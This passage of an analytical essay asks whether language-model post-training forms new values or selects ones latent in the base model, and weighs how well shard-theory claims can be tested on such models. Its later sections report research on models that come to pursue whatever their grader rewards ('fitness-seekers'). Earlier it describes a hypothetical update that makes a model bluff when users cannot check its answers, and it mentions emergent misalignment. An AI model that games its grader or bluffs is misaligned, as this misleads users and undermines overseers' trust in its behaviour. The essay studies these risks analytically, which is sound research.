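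This shows that a rank-one update is enough for some kinds of reinforcement, but not that training produces one when the rank is unconstrained. Suppose a task requires the layer's output to change by d whenever it receives a unit-length input v. The rank-one update d vᵀ does this, but so does d vᵀ + N for any matrix N with Nv = 0, and N can have a rank as high as 4,095. Nothing makes full training favor the rank-one update, and it may well produce a high-rank update of which only a small part matters for the task.

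The measured rank can also be misleading because it counts every independent direction equally, however little the weights move along it. An update dominated by one large direction can therefore still have full rank. Rounding can also increase the rank. For example, if training changes the first row of a two-by-two matrix by 2 and 1 and the second row by 4 and 2, the update has rank one because its second row is twice its first. If rounding removes the change of 1, the update's first row becomes 2 and 0, which is no longer a multiple of the second, so the rank rises to two. Bfloat16 can have the same effect on a much larger scale by rounding away small changes. The update measured from the stored weights can therefore have nearly full rank even if the underlying change is much simpler.

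The more important limitation for questions about values is that Thinking Machines Lab compared only scores. Two models can be equally good at mathematics and still treat users differently, just as two agents can do equally well in training mazes when one cares about the goal and the other about red things. Nobody has shown that training a rank-one adapter produces the same character as full training.

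In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained far fewer parameters than a rank-one update requires. Their method breaks each frozen weight matrix down into its main directions and trains a few numbers that control fixed random mixtures of them. Many matrices share each number, so changing one affects a large part of the network. Training only 13 of these numbers (26 bytes) with reinforcement learning raised the score of a Qwen model with 7.6 billion weights from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of word problems in school mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 13 numbers reached 83%.

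The 15-point gain may exaggerate how much the model learned. Elsewhere in the paper, the same Qwen model scores 88% on GSM8K before this training, and training 13 parameters raises that to 92%. Since its score depends this much on the test set-up, the model may partly be learning how to present its answers. Morris and colleagues also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Their results on harder material are more convincing. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training 196 parameters achieved 87% of the improvement from training all of them.

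A method for solving word problems can't fit into 26 bytes, so the ability must come almost entirely from the frozen weights. Training makes the model use that ability more reliably. The same might be true of a value such as honesty, but Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics.

### How much information does reward provide?

Thinking Machines Lab had expected low ranks to be enough because rewards contain little information. In one of its experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per attempt, the rewards contained at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-one adapter for that model has about 3 million weights. The same calculation gives 5.3 million bits for R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning directly from a base model. The researchers predict that a low-rank adapter could reproduce R1-Zero's result too.

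Pretraining provides far more information than reinforcement learning. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), a model can learn roughly three bits from each token for most of pretraining. Over ten trillion tokens, that is 30 trillion bits, nearly six million times as many as R1-Zero received in rewards. The essay also estimates that, for the same amount of compute, reinforcement learning provides between a thousand and a million times less information than pretraining. The gap grows as tasks get longer, because a model may have to write a million tokens before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded.

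These are upper limits. The essay notes that a model need not absorb everything it could learn, and that much of what pretraining teaches, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment, is of little use. Partial credit can also provide more than one bit per attempt, and supervised fine-tuning provides information with every token, as pretraining does.

This part of the premise holds up well, but it distinguishes language models from the baby less sharply than it may seem. A baby who drinks juice three times a day has about a thousand rewarding experiences in a year. If each one is worth one bit, she receives far less information from reward than R1-Zero did. Under shard theory, she should still develop a fairly elaborate attachment to juice, because she learns the concepts through prediction and reward only has to strengthen their influence.

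The same reasoning applies to a language model, whose computations determine what a single bit of reward strengthens. Morris and colleagues treat everything in an answer that is unrelated to its success as noise, which cancels out over many attempts. That is reasonable if the goal is a high score. But a value could still grow out of something that happened to accompany success for long enough, and it would not be included in the 320,000 bits.

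### Is post-training still brief?

Post-training used to be brief. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that pretraining typically used about 100 times as much compute. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to benefit from much more reinforcement learning. At that point, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute, and required far less additional compute because the starting amount was so small. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but expected growth at such rates to last little more than a year.

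DeepSeek later gave one of its models a post-training budget of more than 10% of its pretraining cost. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, went further in early 2026. According to its *Introducing Composer 1.5*, the company used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for the previous version of its coding model, and post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. Cursor's *Composer* gives a figure of 85% for "additional training and RL" in a successor, Composer 2.5. That figure doesn't measure reinforcement learning alone, because Cursor also continued pretraining the open model it started from.

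Cursor specialises in programming and builds on other companies' base models, so its models could be exceptions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who wrote a textbook on RLHF, thinks they are not. In *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026), he estimates that reinforcement now uses more compute than pretraining on balance. His example is Beam, a 501-billion-weight model that the American company Reflection AI released in October 2026. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips for just under four weeks, then ran reinforcement on about 10,500 chips of the same type for another four weeks. By that count, reinforcement took at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

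Chip time overstates reinforcement's share of the calculation, however, because the model spends much of that stage writing attempts, which chips do less efficiently than processing existing text. When Epoch AI estimated the cost of training runs in 2026, it assumed that chips achieve 15% to 35% of their top speed in pretraining but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement. If Beam's chips ran at the middle of each range, its two stages would have involved roughly similar amounts of calculation.

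Beam made over 100 million attempts during those four weeks. Even at one full bit per attempt, the rewards would have contained only about 100 million bits. A developer can therefore use as much compute for reinforcement as for pretraining and still provide only a tiny fraction of the information, because most of the compute goes into generating the attempts to be scored.

For shard theory, this extra behaviour may matter more than the cost. A model that makes 100 million attempts has many more chances for a preference to influence what it does next, and therefore which behaviour reward strengthens. Post-training of this kind can no longer be described as a light adjustment to a finished model.

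### A small update can still change a model's values

The effect of post-training on behaviour can't be inferred from any of these numbers. Similarly, developers often judge a base model's capabilities by its pretraining loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that this measure leaves out whatever reinforcement learning adds.

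A measurement of the base model can miss much of what post-training changes. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their pretraining losses were nearly identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than the reasoning model o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. These comparisons are rough because the evaluations used different settings, and the index covers only capabilities.

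Changing a model's values could take an even smaller update than changing its capabilities. Suppose v represents situations where the user can't check the answer, and d makes the model more likely to bluff. Specifying the update d vᵀ for a single matrix takes 8,192 numbers. The update might barely change the model's behavior when the user can check the answer, and most tests would miss it, but most people would still say the model had become less honest. Real training can have broader effects, as in emergent misalignment, where fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations.

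A large change to the weights can also leave values unchanged. Zhu and colleagues rotated a pretrained model's matrices without affecting anything it would write. Counting the changed weights would make this look drastic.

The premise is therefore right about the information in rewards, but out of date about compute for models such as Beam and Composer. Low-rank updates are often enough for reinforcement learning on mathematics, but unrestricted training produces updates of nearly full rank in the stored weights. These findings don't rule out that post-training has given a language model new values. They also make it plausible that the base model already contained most of what post-training brings out, in which case changing a few numbers can have a large effect.

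## Does post-training form values or select ones already there?

On the formation account, post-training builds new values, while on the selection account it gives more weight to values the base model can already express. Suppose a language model is kind to its users after reinforcement learning. The reward may have built that kindness, much as sugar built the baby's attachment to juice. But the base model could already write as a kind character, a flattering one or a hostile one, and the reward may only have made the kind one appear more often. The finished model could look the same either way. This attribution problem affects almost any attempt to use a language model's values as evidence about shard theory.

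### What the two accounts predict

The mathematics of RLHF gives selection a precise form. Developers usually penalise a model for drifting away from the model it started as. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x, y)) / Z

Here y is an answer to the prompt x, r is its reward, β sets how much the reward counts against the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Training scales the base model's probability for each answer up or down according to the reward.

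For a rough illustration, treat three characters as three possible answers. The kind one earns a reward of 1, the flattering one 0 and the hostile one −1, and β is 3. The same reward then has very different effects on two base models:

| | Kind | Flattering | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First base model | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| First model after training | 92% | 8% | Under 1% |
| Second base model | 1% | 79% | 20% |
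| Second model after training | 20% | 79% | 1% |

If post-training selects existing values, changing the base model while holding the reward fixed should change the resulting values. If it forms values, models with different starting points should become more alike as they train longer on the same reward.

The reverse experiment, which keeps the base model and changes the reward, is less informative because both accounts predict a change in values. But if the reward selects a character, the model should also take on that character's other traits, even if nobody rewarded them, while building values one at a time could produce a combination that no character in the pretraining text has.

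The distinction between forming values and selecting them is blurry. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so in principle a large enough reward could "select" a character that the base model would write once in a trillion answers, though it would be odd to say that character was already there. It is more useful to ask how probable the behaviour was before post-training, and whether the network produces it with computations it already had.

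### Reward models inherit values

The best evidence on the effect of changing the base model comes from the reward models used in RLHF, which developers usually build from language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The study used 54 prompts that call for a one-word answer. Half were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and half asked about the worst thing.

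A reward model can score every word in its vocabulary, so the researchers could compare complete rankings. They used 263 words from a list that psychologists use to measure agency (success, freedom, ability) and communion (love, family, friendship). The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the words were scored as answers to what the worst thing ever is. The effects were moderate, between 0.40 and 0.43 standard deviations. On average, the Gemma-based models' ten highest-ranked words included five about communion and none about agency, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 about communion and 2.3 about agency.

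The ten models came from different developers, so their training data could have caused some of this. But Christian and colleagues found the same split in the word probabilities of the pretrained Llama and Gemma models. They also trained reward models from small instruction-tuned versions of both, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 human preferences, the gap stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. It took roughly 100,000 preferences to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, and even then both still differed from a third family, Qwen.

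Neither account predicts this in its pure form. The models became more alike under the same training, as the formation account requires, but some differences from their starting points remained. The evidence is also indirect, because a reward model learns to predict people's choices and never receives a reward itself. In addition, one-word answers are a limited measure of values.

The result complicates the experiment that would settle the question. A developer who switches the base model from Llama to Gemma may also switch to a reward model built on Gemma, which would change the reward too. To hold the reward fixed, a researcher would have to use the same reward model for both base models.

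### When do a model's values appear?

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four Llama and Qwen base models, with three to eight billion weights each, through post-training. At intervals during training, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether to stop immigration, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. They defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average stance.

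Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change, and did so quickly. Training the smallest Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first 9% of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points and did not raise the share of neutral ones. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, not to give them views on immigration.

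Training on standard preference datasets then usually changed the models' stances less than fine-tuning had. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal, which slightly understates it. On climate change, for example, PPO raised the share of supportive answers by 20 points. The researchers suspected that the datasets limited the effect. The preferred and rejected answers often differed in style but took the same stance, so comparing them could not teach a model which stance to take.

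Bhatia and colleagues tested this by generating pairs of answers with opposite stances to 9,453 prompts. Direct preference optimization on these pairs raised the smallest Llama model's support for immigration by 53 points when the supportive answers were preferred. PPO, the only method in the study that uses reinforcement, barely changed the model's support in either direction. They attribute this to the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

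In these training runs, imitation had largely set the models' stances before reward was used, so a finished model's opinions aren't necessarily an example of what reward does. This doesn't show that reward can't change stances, since the standard datasets gave little incentive to change them and the penalty limited how far PPO could move the model. Bhatia and colleagues also didn't study pretraining, so their results don't show whether fine-tuning built the neutral stance or selected it. Selection is possible, since a base model's training data certainly includes plenty of noncommittal answers.

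### The persona selection model

Anthropic's *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the clearest statement of the selection account. It argues that pretraining teaches a network to simulate a huge range of characters, or personas, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. In this account, post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with that character. The version on the forum GreaterWrong also treats each training example as evidence about who the Assistant is, which makes characters who would have given the answer in the example more probable and the others less so.

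This would explain some strange side effects of narrow training. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it began to answer other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, even putting the number of US states at 38, though nobody had trained it on that. Someone who uses those bird names is more likely to be writing in the nineteenth century, and the model seems to have adopted the whole character of such a writer.

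There is also evidence from inside the networks. Researchers who studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found a pattern of activity that strongly controls the bad behaviour and is also active when the model reads quotations from morally dubious characters. Another group found a direction in models' activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters and exists before post-training. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current methods may be better at finding patterns that post-training reused than ones it created, which could bias this evidence.

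Marks and colleagues' account leaves considerable room for post-training to form things that were not already there. Post-training can teach new skills, such as the syntax for calling a particular tool, which no character in the pretraining text knew. It can also refine the Assistant's personality. Nor do they claim that personas explain everything a model does. They suggest that a model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch between characters until one holds the user's attention, even though no single character has that aim. Reward would have formed this mechanism, which would fit the definition of a shard rather well.

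One of their experiments suggests an influence of this broader kind. They wrote a passage in which a user is about to flip a coin. Heads means the model will get an easy problem about dice, and tails means it must write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the user's sentence, it gave heads a probability of 88% and tails 1%. Across 50 variations, its base model typically stayed near even odds. The preference therefore came from post-training, and it affected words that were supposed to be the user's.

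A commenter on *The persona selection model* objected that its supporters could have explained the opposite results just as easily. Training on insecure code makes models more malicious in general, supposedly because malicious people write insecure code. If it hadn't, supporters could have said that most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean no harm. The reply was that the code in the experiment looked too egregious to be innocent mistakes, and that the relevant question is whether the model becomes more malicious than it was before training. The commenter conceded that the bird names were harder to explain away. The objection still has some force, because the account makes firm predictions only if someone can say beforehand which character the training data suggests. Shard theory has a similar difficulty, since its predictions depend on which computations were active when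 the reward arrived.

Another commenter expected heavier reinforcement to gradually distort the Assistant persona rather than replace it with a different one. Marks and colleagues agree that more post-training gives more opportunity for something new to form, but they did not find their account less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

### Does reinforcement create abilities or draw them out?

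Researchers have a parallel dispute about abilities, where measurement is easier because a program can check the answers. They often use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 therefore measures how reliably a model solves a problem, while pass@256 comes closer to measuring whether it can solve it at all.

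Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) on mathematics, code and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both were given many attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In a separate run, training raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

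Base models could have reached some of these answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning on the hardest problems the models solved. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 of these problems. Reinforcement learning seems to have made good solutions more frequent but some rare ones even rarer.

Much of the improvement is possible even without a reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) drew answers from a base model approximately in proportion to the fourth power of their probability, so an answer twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely to be drawn. On a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.6% to 74.8%, compared with 78.5% after reinforcement learning. A simpler method, which sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, reached 69%.

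But this sharpening is a poor model of how values change, because it favours whatever was most probable to begin with. It would produce a flatterer 87% of the time from the three characters of the first base model in the table above, whereas the reward produced a kind character. So even if reward only selects among existing characters, it can select one that was uncommon in the base model.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce trained models' performance by steering their base models. They identified recurring steps in the trained models' reasoning, such as checking a result or backtracking, and for each step found a change to the base model's internal activity that would induce it. The base model then generated the text, and the researchers used the trained model to determine when to apply each change.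 For models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the improvement over the base model, although the researchers steered only 5% to 12% of the tokens. It recovered just 11% for models that had learned by imitating a stronger model's reasoning.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, whereas imitation can install new ones. The hybrid had a lot of help, since the researchers fitted the pushes to the trained model's output and used that model to time them. But the hybrids for the imitation-trained models had the same kind of help, so that help can't easily explain the large difference.

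Other work has found new abilities. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged reinforcement learning let a model solve some problems that its base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) also tried to extend the abilities of five models with seven or eight billion weights. Ordinary RLVR lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 points. This is partly because a model learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, since every attempt then has an advantage of zero.

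Cai and colleagues raised this limit with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near the limit of a model's ability, trained the model to imitate the teacher's worked solutions, and then applied reinforcement. Average pass@256 ended 9.8 points higher than the original models'. In this case, the new ideas probably came from the teacher, and reward made them reliable.

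Yue, Venhoff and their colleagues tested no models with more than 32 billion weights, far fewer than Beam has. The rare successes seem to occur in larger and newer base models too. The technical report *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a 120-billion-weight base model from NVIDIA that can occasionally solve difficult tasks without worked examples in the prompt.

Such a success is becoming harder to interpret, because a recent base model's training data may include text by models that have already been through reinforcement learning. An ability or character already present in the base model may therefore come from an earlier model's rewards. Marks and colleagues think that information about past chatbots already influences the characters that new ones adopt.

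Pass@256 is also a bad guide to values. Solving a problem once in 256 attempts shows that a model has the ability, but having a value means acting on it fairly reliably in the relevant situations, so a model that tells the truth once in 256 attempts is not honest. A base model can write as almost anyone, so it lacks that reliability. Post-training can add it even if the base model could already produce every honest sentence.

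### Does selection count against shard theory?

In the juice story, reward explains both what the baby values and how strongly. If post-training selects existing values, the content of a language model's values comes mostly from pretraining text, and reward only explains which of them prevail. Predicting those values would then require studying the base model at least as closely as the rewards. That would weaken the search Udell described for systematic relationships between rewards and values.

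A shard theorist can reply that reinforcing existing computations is what the theory describes. The baby could already move her arm before her first reward, and the diamond robot could already walk towards diamonds. Venhoff and colleagues' result fits this description well, because learning when to backtrack means learning the contexts in which an existing computation should influence what happens next.

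The reply is right about the mechanism, but it makes the evidence less valuable. Anyone who accepts the policy gradient equation will expect reward to act on behaviour the model already produces, and the model to learn nothing from a problem when every attempt fails. These findings therefore can't favour shard theory over a rival that accepts the same equation. The result about timing is more informative because the equation doesn't settle in advance whether reinforcement will teach the model new steps or when to use old ones. However, that result concerns mathematical reasoning, not values.

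Selection therefore doesn't refute shard theory, but it does make the theory less predictive. The same rewards can lead to different values in different language models, depending on which characters each base model can already play and how readily it plays them.

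## Which shard-theoretic claims can a language model put to the test?

Shard theory consists of several claims, and a single result can support one while undermining another. Suppose a developer trains two copies of a language model with the same rewards in the same order, changing only the random numbers the training software uses, and the copies end up with different values. This would support the claim that values depend on the accidents of training, but it would count against the claim that developers can reliably choose a model's values by choosing its rewards.

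Lawrence Chan's nine theses, from December 2022, let readers accept or reject shard-theoretic claims one at a time. Chan sympathised with many of the intuitions behind the theory but had reservations about every thesis.

Another distillation from the same winter separates the claims that need the concept of a shard from those that don't. One can believe that people acquire most of their values during their lives, or that an agent's behaviour depends on the whole course of its training, without believing in shards. The claims about shards build on one another. The most modest is that shards are active only in certain contexts. A more ambitious claim is that they use a world model to agree on coherent plans, and the most speculative is that they eventually negotiate a single set of goals. Evidence against this negotiation would not refute the more modest claims.

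### What makes a test fair

A result is a fair test of shard theory if the theory makes a prediction in that setting and a rival theory makes a different one. The likelihood ratio measures the difference. It is the probability of the result if shard theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. If those are the only two candidates, Bayes' rule gives

odds after = odds before × P(result | shard theory) ÷ P(result | rival)

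Suppose a model is kind to its users after post-training, and this outcome had a probability of 0.9 under both theories. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the result doesn't favor either theory, however many kind models developers produce.

Suppose the probability that changing the order of the rewards changes a model's final values is 0.6 under shard theory and 0.2 under the rival. Someone who initially gave shard theory a probability of 0.3 starts with odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43. If the order does change the values, the likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to about 1.29, a probability of about 0.56. If the order makes no difference, the ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.8, or 0.5, and the probability falls to about 0.18.

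A null result can be weaker evidence than a positive one. If the experiment detects a real effect only half the time and never gives a false alarm, a positive result still raises the probability from 0.3 to 0.56, but a null result lowers it only to 0.25. A null result would leave the probability at 0.3 only if the experiment had no chance of detecting an effect.

The same experiment may also be a weaker test on a language model than on a learner trained from scratch. Copies of a language model start with the same concepts and much of the same behaviour, so even a shard theorist might expect the order of rewards to matter less. If the effect has a probability of only 0.3 under shard theory and still 0.2 under the rival, a positive result raises the probability of shard theory from 0.3 to 0.39.

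A test result can also favor shard theory over one rival and not another. Udell named two rivals: that an agent learns to value a single random stand-in for reward, and that it always pursues reward itself. For language models, a third is the selection account, in which the base model already had the values. If a model ignores an easy chance to collect reward, that is evidence against the view that it always pursues reward, but the selection account can explain it as well as shard theory can.

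### What the theorists offered

Shard theorists have proposed language models as a test of the theory. In *Shard Theory*, Udell wrote that researchers could immediately test the theory's confident predictions in reinforcement learning agents, and could also test "less confident predictions" about language models. Udell meant models that learn from a stream of text that their own outputs don't affect. Udell's overview treats this learning as a special case of reinforcement learning, and recommends it partly because it is much easier to get working.

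A model trained with RLVR is closer to shard theory's central case than the models Udell had in mind, because it learns from its own attempts. It would be odd to accept a base model as evidence about the theory but exclude Beam, which made over 100 million such attempts.

Udell left the predictions to later posts, however. The overview does set a demanding standard: shard theorists should be able to predict, ahead of time, which specific values a given set of rewards will produce.

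### The claims one by one

The table lists Chan's nine theses, followed by a claim from the juice story that is not among them.

| Claim | What the learner needs | Does post-training supply it? | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agents are well modelled as collections of shards | Separate influences that past rewards strengthened | Partly, since many influences predate reward | Values that ignore large differences in reward between contexts |
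| 2. Shards care about concepts in the agent's world model | A world model | Pretraining supplies it | Trained preferences that follow wording instead of meaning |
| 3. Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | A planner that responds to several influences | Unclear | Nothing definite, because nobody has specified the bids or the planner |
| 4. The reward function is a poor guide to an agent's goals | Varied tasks, some with flawed checks | Yes | A model that does whatever it believes will earn reward |
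| 5. Strategic shards take control | The ability to avoid situations that strengthen other shards | Only a little | Long training in which reflexive shards keep their influence |
| 6. Values depend on the path of training, and little on the network's design | Choices that affect later rewards, and comparable networks | Partly | The same values after very different sequences of reward |
| 7. Developers can reliably shape values through the reward schedule | Control over rewards and their order | Yes, but the base model also matters | Different values from the same schedule |
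| 8. Goal misgeneralization is not a separate problem for alignment | Reliable control over values | Only if claim 7 is true | Repeated failure to predict how values carry over to new situations |
| 9. The theory is a good account of human values | A human | No | No result from a language model |
| Concepts and values grow together | Almost no concepts at the first reward | No | No result from ordinary post-training |

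In claim 8, goal misgeneralization means competently pursuing the wrong goal in a new situation. For example, an agent that learned to head for red things ignores a goal that is no longer red.

Pope thinks language models already support the first claim, and on AXRP counted the "sheer degree of contextuality" in their values as a win for the theory. But a base model's apparent values also change from one prompt to the next, before it has received any reward. Even an agent with a single goal behaves differently in different situations. For example, a chess player who only wants to win chooses different moves in different positions. Some variation between contexts is almost certain on any theory, so observing it is little evidence for shard theory in particular.

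Pope also predicted that no useful system will pursue the same thing in every context. The word "useful" matters because Pope's example is a model that did pursue one thing everywhere. After too much training on a reward for positive sentiment, it steered every conversation towards a wedding party. When it couldn't, it ended the document and began a new one about a wedding party. Developers don't release models like this, so the models people use partly reflect what developers choose to keep.

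A more informative test is whether a behavior stays in the contexts where it was rewarded. Suppose developers reward a model for bluntness only when it reviews code. If the bluntness stays in code reviews, it matches the reward history, as shard theory would suggest. If the model also becomes impatient and opinionated elsewhere, the reward may instead have selected a blunt character.

Chan's simplest example of path dependence is an agent that assumes every untried action is bad and always takes the action that looks best. Once a route has earned it a reward, it follows that route forever. A language model can get stuck in a similar way if it learns from its own attempts, but not if it learns by direct preference optimization on a fixed set of answers. The order of those answers may still affect the model. Chan expected pretraining and imitation to solve many of these exploration problems,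 which is another reason to expect path dependence to be weaker in language models.

Existing language models are a poor test of whether a network's design affects the values it learns. Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text as well as their design, so differences in values between reward models built on them could come from either. Chan was confused by this part of the theory and pointed out that small networks of different designs learn quite different methods for the same arithmetic.

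Steering by reward schedule is easier to test, because developers control a language model's rewards far more closely than parents control a child's. Chan agreed that a suitable schedule exists in principle but expected it to be hard to find, warning that small networks had learned different solutions from identical data because they started with different random weights. With a language model, the result also depends on the base model. The claim can still be tested if the theorist studies the base model before predicting the result, rather than using it afterwards to excuse a failed prediction.

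The claim about strategic shards depends on the agent having some control over its own training. A shard for healthy eating might steer someone away from the sweet shop, so that the shard for sweets never becomes active or gets reinforced. In Chan's toy version, each shard adds a number to a score for the action it favours, and the agent chooses between actions with probabilities that depend on the scores. If two shards are equally strong, the agent takes the action each one favours half the time. If reinforcement adds 3 to the strategic shard's score and nothing to the other's, the agent takes the strategic shard's action 95% of the time.

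In post-training, developers choose most of the tasks, so a model that tends not to flatter people still receives prompts that invite flattery. The model has more control within a long task, where its early actions determine what it faces later, but it can't choose the next task.

Post-training can't test whether concepts and values grow together, because reinforcement learning comes last in the standard pipeline. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes this pipeline. Pope mentioned an exception in which researchers used human preferences throughout pretraining, and described it as essentially reinforcement learning. However, those preferences applied to existing text, not to anything the model had tried.

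Language models can't test shard theory's account of human values, because they aren't people. Chan argued that the theory could still be right about AI even if it failed for people, because AI systems start out closer to a blank slate. That premise was natural for game-playing agents, but it isn't true of language models.

### Could any result count against the theory?

Chan found no precise definition of a shard or procedure for identifying one in a network. This is a serious problem for the first claim, because if any influence on a decision counts as a shard, every agent consists of shards and no experiment could show otherwise. A commenter on *Shard Theory* objected to Udell's phrase "if shard theory is true", arguing that a research programme can't be true. Udell conceded that the wording was sloppy and suggested asking instead whether the theory was "the right basic outlook".

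Pope and Turner anticipated the charge that their theory could explain anything. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner was working, gives an example the theory can explain. Seeing a friend smile activates a person's reward circuitry, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit. Pope and Turner contrasted such cases with an invented claim, that people are anxious around very tall sunflowers. No inborn reward circuit responds to sunflowers, so shard theory has no explanation for a widespread fear of them, and no such fear exists. Pope called this "a retrodiction instead of a prediction".

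Another commenter on Udell's overview made a similar point about experiments in which people obeyed cruel orders from an authoritative man in a lab coat. Under shard theory, we would not expect people to become as deferential around a chihuahua.

These examples show that the theory rules something out, but not very much. Everybody knew that people aren't afraid of sunflowers, and most theories of human motivation would predict the same. The theory rules out much less about individuals. One of its supporters suggested that a person might dislike taking COVID tests because a positive result once meant isolating alone. That is plausible, but if the same person had become keener on tests, one could have explained it by saying that knowing the result was a relief.

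The theory is similarly loose about how differences in experience affect values. Path dependence suggests that different experiences should produce different values. Pope also told Filan that blind and sighted people have much the same values despite their very different sensory experience, and concluded that human values are fairly robust. Both can be true, but unless the theory specifies which differences in experience matter, and by how much, it fits similar values and different ones equally well.

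The main rival to shard theory has the same weakness. As Pope pointed out, one can describe anything as maximizing some utility function (a score for how good each outcome is). A brick, for example, can be described as maximizing its compliance with the laws of physics.

It is easier to check whether past rewards explain a preference in a language model than in a person, because a developer can log every reward a model receives, while nobody has a record of every reward in a person's childhood. If a model develops a preference that no logged reward favoured, a shard theorist can't attribute it to a forgotten reward. The theorist could still attribute it to pretraining, so the log is most useful for preferences that the base model demonstrably lacked.

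### Does broader training favour the pursuit of reward?

Chan's selection argument directly challenges the claim that reward is a poor guide to an agent's goals. Training favours agents that earn more reward. In narrow training, many features, such as the red objects in Turner's mazes, always accompany reward, but fewer do so across all tasks as the tasks become more varied. An agent that pursues an imperfect stand-in for reward will sometimes lose reward, so training should favour an agent that pursues reward directly.

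Suppose an agent could learn to pursue any of 1,000 proxies for reward, and half of the remaining proxies fail to match reward on each new kind of task. After ten kinds of task, about one proxy is left. Reward itself can never be ruled out this way, because it matches by definition.

The calculation assumes that an agent must pursue the same goal everywhere, which shard theory denies. An agent could seek red objects in mazes, checkmate in chess and passing tests in programming. Each goal works perfectly in its own setting, even though none works in all three. Doing each task as intended would work in every setting, as pursuing reward would, so variety alone doesn't favour reward over the task unless some of the checks are flawed.

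Turner answered arguments of this kind with an analogy. A gunsmith who knows about natural selection but not about biology reasons that sniper rifles would give wolves an enormous advantage, and concludes that wolves will evolve them. The advantage is real, but no series of mutations produces a rifle. Likewise, a large possible reward has no effect on an agent that never happens to find a way to get it.

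This reply is good for a learner that starts nearly blank, but much weaker for a language model, which already has the concept of a grader and can reason about what the grader wants. *Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a related case that reward-seeking is a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means. One general rule, "work out what scores well and do it", could replace many local attachments. Whether the general rule is easier for networks to learn is an empirical question.

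Post-training now provides more of the variety that Chan's argument requires. Karpathy, quoted by Willison, described the RLVR of 2025 as training across a number of environments, such as mathematics and code puzzles. Some evidence also supports the predicted trend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model increasingly followed what it believed its grader rewarded as reinforcement learning went on. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like that of "fitness-seekers", agents motivated mainly to do well in training and evaluations.

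A model that writes whatever its grader will like might not be a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, so it might not refute Turner's version of the claim. But we could predict its behaviour very well from its rewards, which would contradict Chan's broader version.

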